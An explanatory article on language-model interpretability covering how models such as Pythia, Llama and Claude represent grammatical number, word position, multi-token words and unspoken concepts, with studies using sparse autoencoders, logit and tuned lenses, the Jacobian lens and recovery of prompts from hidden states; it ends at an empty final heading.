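Solinsky and Pakhomov compared the probabilities of singular and plural forms for 367 verbs, because testing only "is" against "are" would have mixed up grammatical number with other things that affect those words, such as tense. Their score gives more weight to verbs the model is likely to use and penalises interventions that change which verb comes next instead of its form.

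They first looked for entries whose activations barely overlapped between singular and plural prompts. They then replaced an entry's activation in one sentence with its activation in the partner sentence and measured how far the verb score moved. For a plural sentence that receives the singular value, the strength of the effect is

strength = (score after the swap − plural score) / (singular score − plural score)

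A strength of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means the model chose verbs as if the noun were singular. They kept entries with a strength above 0.2.

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Adding one entry to the last token of "The man that the dog sees" made Pythia-70m strongly favour plural verbs, so the entry seemed to be part of the mechanism for agreement with "man". But without the intervention, the entry's activation there depended on whether "dog" was singular or plural, so the model does not use it to make the verb agree with the more distant subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that, besides testing the effect of adding an entry, they had to check whether it is normally active in the right sentences.

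### From the noun to the verb

The word vector for "dogs" already contains plural entries, and the first feed-forward step adds more. In Pythia, this step receives no context, so the entries it adds depend only on the word itself. Attention then carries the information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov changed one plural entry at the noun to its value for a singular noun, an entry for plural verbs at the last token moved 75% of the way to its own value for a singular noun.

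Attention carries the noun's grammatical number by two routes. One goes directly from the noun to the last token. The other passes through the token after the noun, such as "that", where an entry associated with singular subjects normally suppresses a later entry for plural verbs. A plural noun weakens the singular entry, so the plural-verb entry can become active. At the end of both routes, the main effect is to suppress a direction that favours singular verbs, and directly promoting plural verbs matters less.

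The longer route also causes errors. Pythia-70m copies the plural-verb entry to every token after "that", including tokens where a different noun should determine the verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the entry from "lawyers" pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing that entry from the last token in such sentences made singular verbs more likely.

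Solinsky and Pakhomov could not find out how attention picks the right noun. They trained SAEs on queries and keys, then removed the entries one at a time from a head that carries much of the number information. Removal weakened the link by more than half for about 11% of the entries, but it did the same for about 12% of random directions. The model must use something in those vectors to find the subject, but the SAEs did not isolate it.

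### More plural entries than the verb needs

Pythia-70m has more entries that mark plural nouns than entries that affect the verb when researchers change them, whereas an annotator would write "(plural)" only once. Some of what distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones in the model therefore makes no measurable difference to agreement.

The extra entries may have other uses. For example, a plural noun also makes "they" more likely than "it" later in the text, and a score based on verbs would not measure that. Some entries may be artifacts of the SAE. Solinsky and Pakhomov found pairs that behaved almost identically and suspect that the SAE split single features in two.

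Even the entries that affect the verb don't form one general category. Eight in Pythia's word vectors passed the threshold for prompts like "The man that the dog sees". One is strongest on groups of people, such as "women" and "workers", another on objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third on words about art, religion and communication, such as "poems" and "churches". Their effects add up to about 3.6, although 1 would be enough to make a plural sentence behave like a singular one. The effects therefore overlap, and no entry has a fixed share of the total.

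### Plural as a mark, singular as the default

Solinsky and Pakhomov found entries for singular nouns that affected the verb in only one of the four sets of prompts, the one with the longest prompts. They conclude that Pythia-70m represents number as privative, meaning that it marks plural nouns and treats unmarked nouns as singular, instead of marking every noun as one or the other. English spelling is mostly privative too, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none.

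The effects of changing entries support this for Pythia. Removing a plural entry changed the verb much more than adding one did, as would happen if the model produced singular verbs unless there was enough evidence for a plural one. Solinsky and Pakhomov then looked for number entries in the word vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The table gives the strengths for the entry with the largest effect in each model.

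| Model | Prompt type | Plural entry removed | Plural entry added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "The man in the park" | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | "The man that the dog" | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The man in the park" | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | "The man that the dog" | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | "The man in the park" | 0.33 | 0.67 |
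| | "The man that the dog sees" | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | "The man that the dog" | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the two larger models, Gemma and Llama, only one of the entries that affected the verb was for singular nouns, and it was in Llama. Each model had one dominant plural entry, rather than many as in Pythia. Removing the plural entry worked better than adding it in Gemma, as in Pythia, but adding it worked better in Llama. The claim that Llama treats singular as the default therefore rests on the near absence of singular entries.

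That is weaker evidence, because an SAE could produce the same pattern from a two-way code. Suppose plural nouns lie at +1 along some direction and singular nouns at −1. An SAE can rebuild both with a fixed offset of −1 and a single "plural" entry with an activation of 2, so it needs no entry for singular. If singular nouns are more common, this also keeps the number of active entries low. The asymmetry in Pythia and Gemma is harder to explain this way, since it concerns the models' choice of verbs. The search in the larger models covered only their word vectors, so the route from noun to verb is known only for Pythia.

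### Grammatical features shared across languages

In Pythia's output matrix, the direction that favours plural verbs promotes English "are" and "have", as well as French "sont", Portuguese "são" and Italian "hanno". In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested 23 languages for shared representations of grammar. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages.

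For properties such as number, gender and tense, they trained a separate probe for each language on hidden states from the middle layer. They then found the 32 SAE entries that most influenced each probe. Languages shared up to half of these entries for the same property, and the overlap was similar in both models. One entry was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing the entries shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%.

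All of this evidence concerns what probes can read. The SAEs may also make the languages appear to share more features than they do, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mostly on English text. An SAE dictionary learned mostly from English has few entries specific to Turkish, so it reconstructs Turkish hidden states largely from entries learned for English.

To test whether the models use the shared entries, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single entry to a multiple of its highest normal activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other properties. For some properties, changing one entry was not enough, and some interventions produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that entries with a large effect on a probe did not always have a similar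 effect on the text the model wrote.

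## Which position holds the information, and what becomes of the original word

In a GPT-type model, attention never brings in information from later positions, so a word's hidden states cannot reflect anything that comes after it.

In Lee and Trott's diagram, the second layer marks "bank" as a financial institution in "John wants his bank to cash the". "Cash" comes two words after "bank", so it can't affect the hidden states there, though a reader will probably assume that it settled the meaning. Those hidden states are the same as in "John wants his bank to stop eroding". They may well lean towards the financial sense anyway, which is more common and goes better with "his".

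The same is true of "flies", which is a noun in "Fruit flies like a banana" and a verb in "Fruit flies like a brick if you throw it hard". Both sentences start with the same two words, so no part-of-speech label at "flies" could be right for both, as with "Cash" at the start of a sentence. If a story begins with the word "John", the hidden states at that word are the same as in every other text that begins with "John". The long parenthesis about Cheryl, Boise and the lost wallet could only appear at a later mention of John, after the story has introduced them.

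The model can store the resolved meaning at any position from the clue onwards. At "cash", it can attend to "bank" and combine information from the two words. It can do so again at "the", where it has to predict "cheque". It may also never build a complete description of John at any single position. If the story continues with "John reached for his", attention at "his" can retrieve the relevant information from the position of "wallet".

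### How BERT revises earlier words

In BERT-type models, later words change the hidden states of earlier ones. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, measured this by running BERT on the first word of a sentence, then on the first two words, and so on. They tested 281 phrases like "This is the public service", where the first noun seems to complete the phrase until the second one arrives. Adding the second noun moved the first noun's hidden state in the last layer by a cosine distance of 0.41, where 0 means no change of direction. In control phrases, such as "This is the public" followed by a comma, a new token moved the state of the token before it by 0.34 on average, so most of the change would have happened with any next token.

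The effect of later words also fades quickly with distance. In longer control sentences, it was almost 0.4 for the next token, about 0.1 for the one after that, and 0.02 to 0.03 for the seventh.

In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", "the grant" first looks like the thing the professor noticed. At that point, BERT's hidden state for "noticed" was further from its final version than it was in a sentence with "that" after "noticed". The difference almost disappeared one word after "gained". GPT-2 can't revise its hidden state for "noticed" in this way.

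Madureira and colleagues also tried words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "can", which would have been the closest test of the running example. The results were inconclusive, partly because the effect of the ambiguity was hard to separate from the effect that any neighbouring word has.

### Giving the model the text twice

Repeating the text gets around the restriction in a GPT-type model, because every word in the second copy comes after the whole first copy. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, used this to make better text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts so that software can search and compare them. A common way to make one is to average the last layer's hidden states over all the words. But "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have the same hidden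 states for their first three words, so the average makes the sentences look too similar.

One experiment tested whether repeating a sentence helps because the hidden states of early words in the second copy can carry information about later words. It used sentences that began identically and ended either with a paraphrase of the original ending or with something different, and averaged the hidden states over the identical beginning only. In a single copy, these averages can't differ. In the second copy, the original's average was typically closer to that of the sentence with the paraphrased ending, so the hidden states of the early words must have picked up information about the later ones.

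Repetition also raised average scores on a standard set of embedding tasks:

| Model | Text once | Text twice |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 44.65 | 50.26 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 45.15 | 55.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.88 | 55.07 |
| Mistral-7B, trained further to make embeddings | 63.98 | 64.68 |

The gain shrinks to 0.7 points after further training, which suggests that a model can learn to make up for most of the restriction. The last row uses a larger set of tasks and only the last position's hidden state, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

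The last position can draw on the whole text even without repetition, but its hidden state isn't necessarily a good summary, because the information a model collects at a position depends on what it has to predict there. Mistral-7B scored 32.52 without further training when only that state was used, well below its score when the hidden states were averaged over all words. When the prompt asked for a one-word summary of the text, the last position scored 54.96, almost as high as with repetition.

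### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the sparse autoencoder entries that affect this choice in Pythia-70m and found entries for objects, subjects and the ends of clauses. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the entries for each reading were active. The model therefore represented both readings at once, which a single annotation such as "(object)" could not record.

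Hanna and Mueller then set the subject entries at "bill" to a high value and the object entries to zero. They also changed the end-of-clause entries at both "signed" and "bill". These changes made the model prefer "was", while changing random entries had no effect. Whether "signed" has an object is a fact about "signed", but the model represents much of it at "bill", the first position where a candidate object appears. However, the selected entries reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly, so they are only part of the mechanism.

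Hanna and Mueller also asked Gemma-2-2b yes-or-no questions about complete garden-path sentences. It answered 83% correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for another. The answers should have depended on any record the model had kept of the sentence's structure, but the entries that mattered for the answers hardly overlapped with those that had mattered for the unfinished sentences (0% and 0.2%). The most influential entries simply made "Yes" or "No" more likely. The overlap depends on the cutoffs for including an entry, so the true figure may be higher, but changing the earlier entries also made little difference to accuracy.

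### Words split into several tokens

A word can also occupy several positions, whereas the annotation analogy assumes it has one. Llama-2-7b cuts "northeastern" into four tokens, "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to the whole word. A GPT-type model can only identify the word with certainty at the last token. Names work similarly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model cannot add information about Seattle at "Space" before it reaches "Needle", because the text might continue with "Station" or "Jam". Sometimes an earlier token is enough, as when "The", "E" and "iff" already suggest the Eiffel Tower.

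Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from Llama's hidden states. At the last token of names and multi-token words, the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it fell sharply in the early layers. This did not happen at other tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the model seems to replace two separate tokens with a representation of the films. Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", though their probes show only that the tokens became harder to read. Erasure is also an unreliable sign that a model treats a sequence as a unit. When they used it to find such units in Wikipedia articles, multi-token words and names made up 45% of the sequences found for Llama-2-7b but only 5% for Llama-3-8b.

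Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a word's last token comes to represent the whole word. They split words that normally have one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which entry in Llama2-7B's table of word vectors was closest to the hidden state at the last piece. The closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and less often in later layers.

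Words that are always split into several tokens have no entry in the table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues asked the model to repeat a word and inserted the last token's hidden state into the prompt. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. The model may have no single representation of those words, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it.

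The newest study, Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026), traces how the pieces of a split word are combined. It compares pairs of split words in Llama2-7B that share their second piece. The model combined "po" and "or" into "poor", but largely failed to build "error" from "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter took the output of attention at "or" in "poor" and put it in the same place in "error". Doing this at layer 1, the model's second layer, closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful cases on average, and the final representation moved towards "poor". In ordinary two-word sequences, a comparable exchange closed only about 6% of the gap.

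When pairs shared their first piece, their attention outputs were almost the same, and swapping the feed-forward output changed the result instead. Attention therefore brings over a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the second. Twelve models followed this pattern, with the process spread over one to ten layers. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' peak at layer 15, because a model can start to assemble a word long before the result resembles an entry in its table of word vectors.

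The process can also go wrong. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible next words, such as "technology". But when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently taking "d" as the beginning of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter could only study words that also have a single-token form, because they needed the intact word for comparison.

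### From the current token to the next one

The first hidden state at a position is the word vector of the current token, and the last has to give a high score to the next token. Somewhere in the layers between, the representation has to change from encoding the current token to predicting the next one.

Take the position of "the" in "John wants his bank to cash the". Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "the current token is 'the'" and (0, 1) for "the next token is 'cheque'". With invented updates, the change might look like this:

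| | Update | Hidden state | Current token "the" | Next token "cheque" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector | none | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| After a middle layer | (−0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| After the last layer | (−0.9, 2) | (0.6, 3) | 0.6 | 3 |

The additive rule never deletes the word vector, but an update can subtract part of it. Normalisation also weakens the vector as more updates are added.

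Researchers can follow the growing prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = unembedding × normalise(hidden state at layer ℓ)

The experiment in which GPT-2's top prediction changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw" used this method to read the hidden states. The unembedding gives scores for the next token, so Kaplan and colleagues identified the current word with a variant that uses the table of word vectors.

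The logit lens can only score tokens in the vocabulary. If the hidden state at "cash" contains the information that the word is a verb, the lens will not display "verb", because "verb" is an unlikely next word. It might rank "the" highly, since "the" often follows the verb. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents such methods to non-experts, adds that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens.

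In early layers, the results may mean very little. The unembedding learned to read the last layer, and earlier hidden states may arrange the same information differently. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network and works poorly on some models, including BLOOM and OPT 125M. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

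scores at layer ℓ = unembedding × (matrix_ℓ × hidden state + offset_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix and offset so that the scores match the model's final output as closely as possible. The two lenses can give very different results for the same layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's were mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. The paper attributes the difference to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers.

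A tool that learns to match the final output may hide the steps that lead to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, also accounts for words the model may produce later.

### How long the original word stays readable

As a hidden state shifts towards the next token, the current token can become harder to identify and then easier again. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at a position (*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, June 2026). They used Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, reached its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The 25-model probing study had found a simpler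 decline, but its probes predicted dictionary words such as "walk", not exact tokens.

Rizwan and colleagues found that meaning, like the original word, was often harder to read in the middle layers. In classification and search tasks, performance rose from the early layers, dropped in the middle and recovered later. This counts against the idea that the word is harder to read there because the model has exchanged it for its meaning.

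They also tested whether shared words make sentences look more alike than their meanings justify. Each test had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the original's words but changed the meaning. An example would be "The dog chased the cat", "A hound ran after the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Layers at every depth failed some tests, but later layers failed less often.

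Many of the failures were in the middle layers where the probe had the most trouble identifying tokens. So word choice can still affect the geometry of hidden states even when it is hard to tell which token is at a given position. Even the two embedding models, whose training rewards similarity in meaning, often failed when only a colour, a size or the relationship between two objects had changed.

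### Recovering the text from hidden states

A word that a linear probe can't identify may still be recoverable by other means. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard GPT-type model, two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's learned numbers. Because the model uses only smooth operations, this distance is either zero for all possible settings of those numbers or zero only for a vanishingly small set of them.
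2. Find one setting where the distance is not zero. For example, an attention head could copy the first token that differs to the last position. This rules out the first possibility.
3. Random starting values then have zero probability of falling in the exceptional set, and ordinary training doesn't move the model into it.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example in which two word vectors led to the same hidden state, because it covers only the states that real prompts produce, and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. The theorem also does not help with "flies" in the two fruit sentences, because a hidden state can identify only the text up to its own position.

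Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, and some prompts must share a hidden state. Nearly all of these prompts would be random strings of tokens, so ordinary texts may never collide. Coarser rounding causes collisions much sooner. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions among its test prompts when the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were rounded to 8 bits per number, but 1,713 colliding pairs when they were rounded to 4 bits.

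To recover a prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues' program tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on them, and keeps the one that reproduces the saved hidden state. It then does the same for each later token in turn. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The program needs the hidden states at every position, although the theorem implies that the last one is enough in principle. The proof doesn't provide an efficient method for using only the last one.

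In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search, which gradually adjusts a vector until it produces the right hidden state and only then picks a token. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search over more candidates, at about 15 to 28 seconds per token. Most errors involved common function words. In their own comparison, the earlier program was faster and more accurate.

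These programs guess a token, run the model on it and check whether the result matches the hidden state. They need a copy of the model to do this. A match identifies the token without interpreting the hidden state, much as police can match a fingerprint to a suspect without learning anything about the suspect from the pattern. The program returns the input text, so for "cash" it returns "cash", not an annotation such as "(verb)".

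Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. That is correct for any property of the preceding text, but it reveals very little about what the model represents explicitly or uses. For example, the hidden state also determines whether the prompt has a prime number of letters, but nobody would expect the model to represent that explicitly or use it. The result does show that "erasure" is too strong a word for what Feucht and colleagues observed, because the hidden states still differed from those of every other text even after a linear probe could no longer read the tokens.

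### The line-of-people analogy

Another popular analogy compares a transformer to a line of people. Each person holds a word and tries to guess the word of the person in front. People can call out questions to everyone behind them, and those with relevant information answer. In attention, the queries are the questions, the keys determine who answers, and the values are the answers. Between questions, each person thinks alone, which represents the feed-forward step.

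The analogy of people in a line, each holding a word, captures two things that the annotated diagram leaves out. Information only moves forward along the line, so the person holding "bank" never hears from the person holding "cash", who comes later. Each person is also trying to predict the next word, so what they find out need not describe the word they hold.

Comparing positions to people in a line who ask and answer questions is misleading, because people would use words. Like the notes in the diagram, the comparison suggests that someone listening in could understand what the positions exchange. An attention head also mixes the values into a single vector instead of returning separate replies.

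The people in the analogy can also still check the word they are holding, however much they learn, whereas a standard transformer keeps no separate copy of the word vector for later layers to use.

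## Grammatical information that the model uses without naming it

Lee and Trott's diagram marks "cash" as a verb by placing the word "verb" next to it. The experiments on grammatical number showed that models use the difference between singular and plural nouns, but not whether anything in a model corresponds to the word "plural". Using a property is a different ability from representing its name, which is why English speakers can put adjectives in the right place long before they learn the word "adjective".

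In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) separate using information from naming it. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a new method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

### How the J-lens works

The logit lens treats all layers as if they arranged information in the same way. The J-lens adds a correction for each layer:

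1. Run the model on a text and change one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t* by a tiny amount. Record how much each number in the final hidden states changes, at position *t* and at every later position. Doing this for every number gives a table of ratios called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over positions and over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix for each layer, J_ℓ.
3. To read a hidden state, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding.

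In symbols:

J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂(final hidden state at t′) / ∂(hidden state at layer ℓ, position t)

scores = softmax(unembedding × normalise(J_ℓ × hidden state))

The averaging matters because a single text can mislead. In a text about counting legs, pushing a hidden state towards "spider" might make "eight" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated texts, such effects mostly disappear, leaving the tendency to output "spider" itself.

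This invented example uses hidden states of two numbers and leaves out normalisation. Suppose the unembedding takes the first number of the final hidden state as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". The matrix for an earlier layer has the rows (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6), which in this simple case are also the directions for "spider" and "ant" at that layer. The hidden state at that layer is (0.8, 2.4).

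| | Hidden state | "spider" | "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| J-lens | (0.8, 2.4) | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| J-lens after exchanging the two words | (2.4, −0.8) | −0.8 | 2.4 |

The J-lens also shows intermediate steps that the tuned lens tends to skip. On one prompt, "Mars" was an unspoken step and "red" was the answer. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model.

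### Exchanging two words

A word in the list might only reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two word directions in the hidden state and leave the rest alone:

before: a × spider direction + b × ant direction + rest

after: b × spider direction + a × ant direction + rest

In the example, the hidden state contains three units of the "spider" direction and one of the "ant" direction:

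3 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.8, 2.4)

1 × (0, 1) + 3 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.4, −0.8)

Claude normally continues the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" at every position changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases.

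The "spider" direction might have included part of the "8" direction, in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate words worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it works out "8".

The evidence from another model is weaker. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), written at Anthropic's invitation, includes a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who repeated several of the paper's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Some worked, but those on arithmetic and rhyme did not. On two-step questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate words. Nanda suspects that the questions were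 too easy, but still accepts that models store intermediate steps in this way.

### An adjective without the label "adjective"

The example closest to the annotated diagram uses a passage that stops where an adjective should follow. Gurnee and colleagues put one of two questions before the passage so that the question could influence the passage's hidden states. They then applied the J-lens at every token of the passage.

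When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", an adjective. Neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the ten highest-scoring words at any position in the passage. When asked "What part of speech do you think the next word will be?", Claude answered "adjective", and words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. The passage was the same both times, so the question must have caused the difference.

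A similar pattern appears in five other examples, which involve past tense, British spelling, formality, tone and the grammatical number of a coming clause. In each case Claude's next word fitted the property, but the property's name appeared at few or no positions unless the question asked for it.

These examples illustrate each property with only one passage. "Absent" means only that a word was outside the top ten. The second question mentions parts of speech, which may have made grammatical terms more likely in general. If "noun" and "verb" also appeared at the same three positions, the list would show that the model was processing grammar there, but not that it had already selected "adjective".

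### Imagining that a noun is a verb

A larger test looks at the label and the property separately. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a noun and told it to imagine that the word was a verb. They did the same with present-tense sentences to be imagined as past, JavaScript code as Python, and lowercase words as capitals, using 24 items of each kind. At the positions of the word, sentence or code, they took two measurements:

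- how strongly the J-lens showed the property's name, such as "verb";
- how strongly a linear probe detected the property itself. They had removed from the probe the 25 word directions that best matched it, so that it could not simply detect the name.

The instruction typically raised the score of the property's name by several standard deviations but shifted the probe's output by no more than about one. Real examples of the property, such as verbs, shifted the output by three to six. "Verb" can therefore become prominent at a noun while the model represents the noun much as before.

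The reverse also happened for some properties. Real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. A hidden state can therefore contain either a property or its name without the other.

The probe can't show that the model uses the property. But the result counts against a simple version of the annotation analogy, in which the model classifies a word by writing "(verb)" next to it.

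### Swapping Spanish for French

Two further experiments test whether the model uses the name. In one of them, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and exchanged its name for that of another language at the positions of the question. For a Spanish passage, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | After exchanging "Spanish" and "French" |
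|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers that named the language or required reasoning about it changed in nearly every trial. The model's ability to continue the text and spot the foreign sentence was largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a label can appear there and may still play no part in what the model is doing.

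The exchange did not change the Spanish words in the passage, so the model could have used them to continue in Spanish. The same words were available when it had to name the language, but its answer matched the exchanged label. The two kinds of task must therefore draw on at least partly different information.

### Counting characters without number words

The other experiment used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to track how many characters it has written to break the line in the right place. Claude did this correctly, but number words were essentially absent from the J-lens.

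When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the line length of one passage, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not change where Claude broke the line.

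That last result adds little, because swapping two directions has almost no effect when the hidden state contains hardly any of either. The more important result is that the J-lens found numbers in the other tasks but none during ordinary writing. It can evidently detect line lengths as numbers, so their absence is informative.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on both the adjective and line-length results, and describe the line-length result as the same information passing from an automatic to an accessible form when a task requires it. "Passing" may be the wrong word, because in the test with imagined verbs the name changed while the property stayed almost the same. The model may produce a name in addition to the information it already uses.

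### Grammar with the strongest words removed

None of these exchanges involved part of speech, but a broader intervention comes closer to grammar. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words Claude was about to say, since removing those would have changed the output directly.

Claude continued to write fluently. Its score on CoLA, a test of whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable, hardly changed, while its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the strongest version of the intervention. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the intervention as deleting such content "entirely", which is an exaggeration because it removed ten directions at a time and made exceptions. The result still shows that judging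 grammar doesn't depend on the words that the J-lens ranks highest.

One possible explanation, from Nanda, is that when many parts of a model produce and use a concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, much as programmers agree on a common data format. If only one part produces the information and only one other part uses it, they don't need a shared direction. This could be true of a fact like "this noun is plural", which is needed mainly for choosing a verb form.

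### How much of a hidden state resembles words

A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so some combination of word directions can rebuild any hidden state exactly. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a hidden state a small number of word directions could rebuild. They added directions one at a time and stopped when the next one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25. Together, these directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions achieved.

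After Claude had read "shark" in a list, the J-lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, only one or two of them were present in a single layer. Dehaene and Naccache therefore think the 25 words amount to a few ideas. But Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out in the same collection that counting words leaves out any concept without a token of its own.

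The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because variance is a poor measure of importance, as with massive activations. A small share of the variance can have a large effect. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a vector for the unspoken concept by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it, without using the J-lens. Word directions accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of that vector's variance. Swapping only this part redirected the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed, swapping the remainder redirected the answer in only 6% of cases.

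To find out what the rest of a hidden state contains, the researchers examined a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of a million entries. They checked whether each entry's direction matched a few words strongly or many words weakly. One entry with strong matches was for numerical limits, and its top words were "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish fragment "lím". Entries with strong matches made up at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer, not counting those that promoted the next token.

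The entries without a strong match mainly tracked low-level syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the loop variable in a certain kind of computer code, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation. The paper's introduction gives the part of speech of the current word as another example. This sorting has the general weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. Also, an entry for a clear category would still count as having no match if the vocabulary had no word for that category.

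The annotation analogy therefore fits "spider" in the question about legs much better than it fits "verb" in ordinary writing. "Spider" corresponds to an English word, later steps use it, and replacing it with "ant" has the same effect as editing a note. But a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. In the experiments, the model handled routine grammar correctly whether or not the name of the property was present.

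### Labels that the lens could miss

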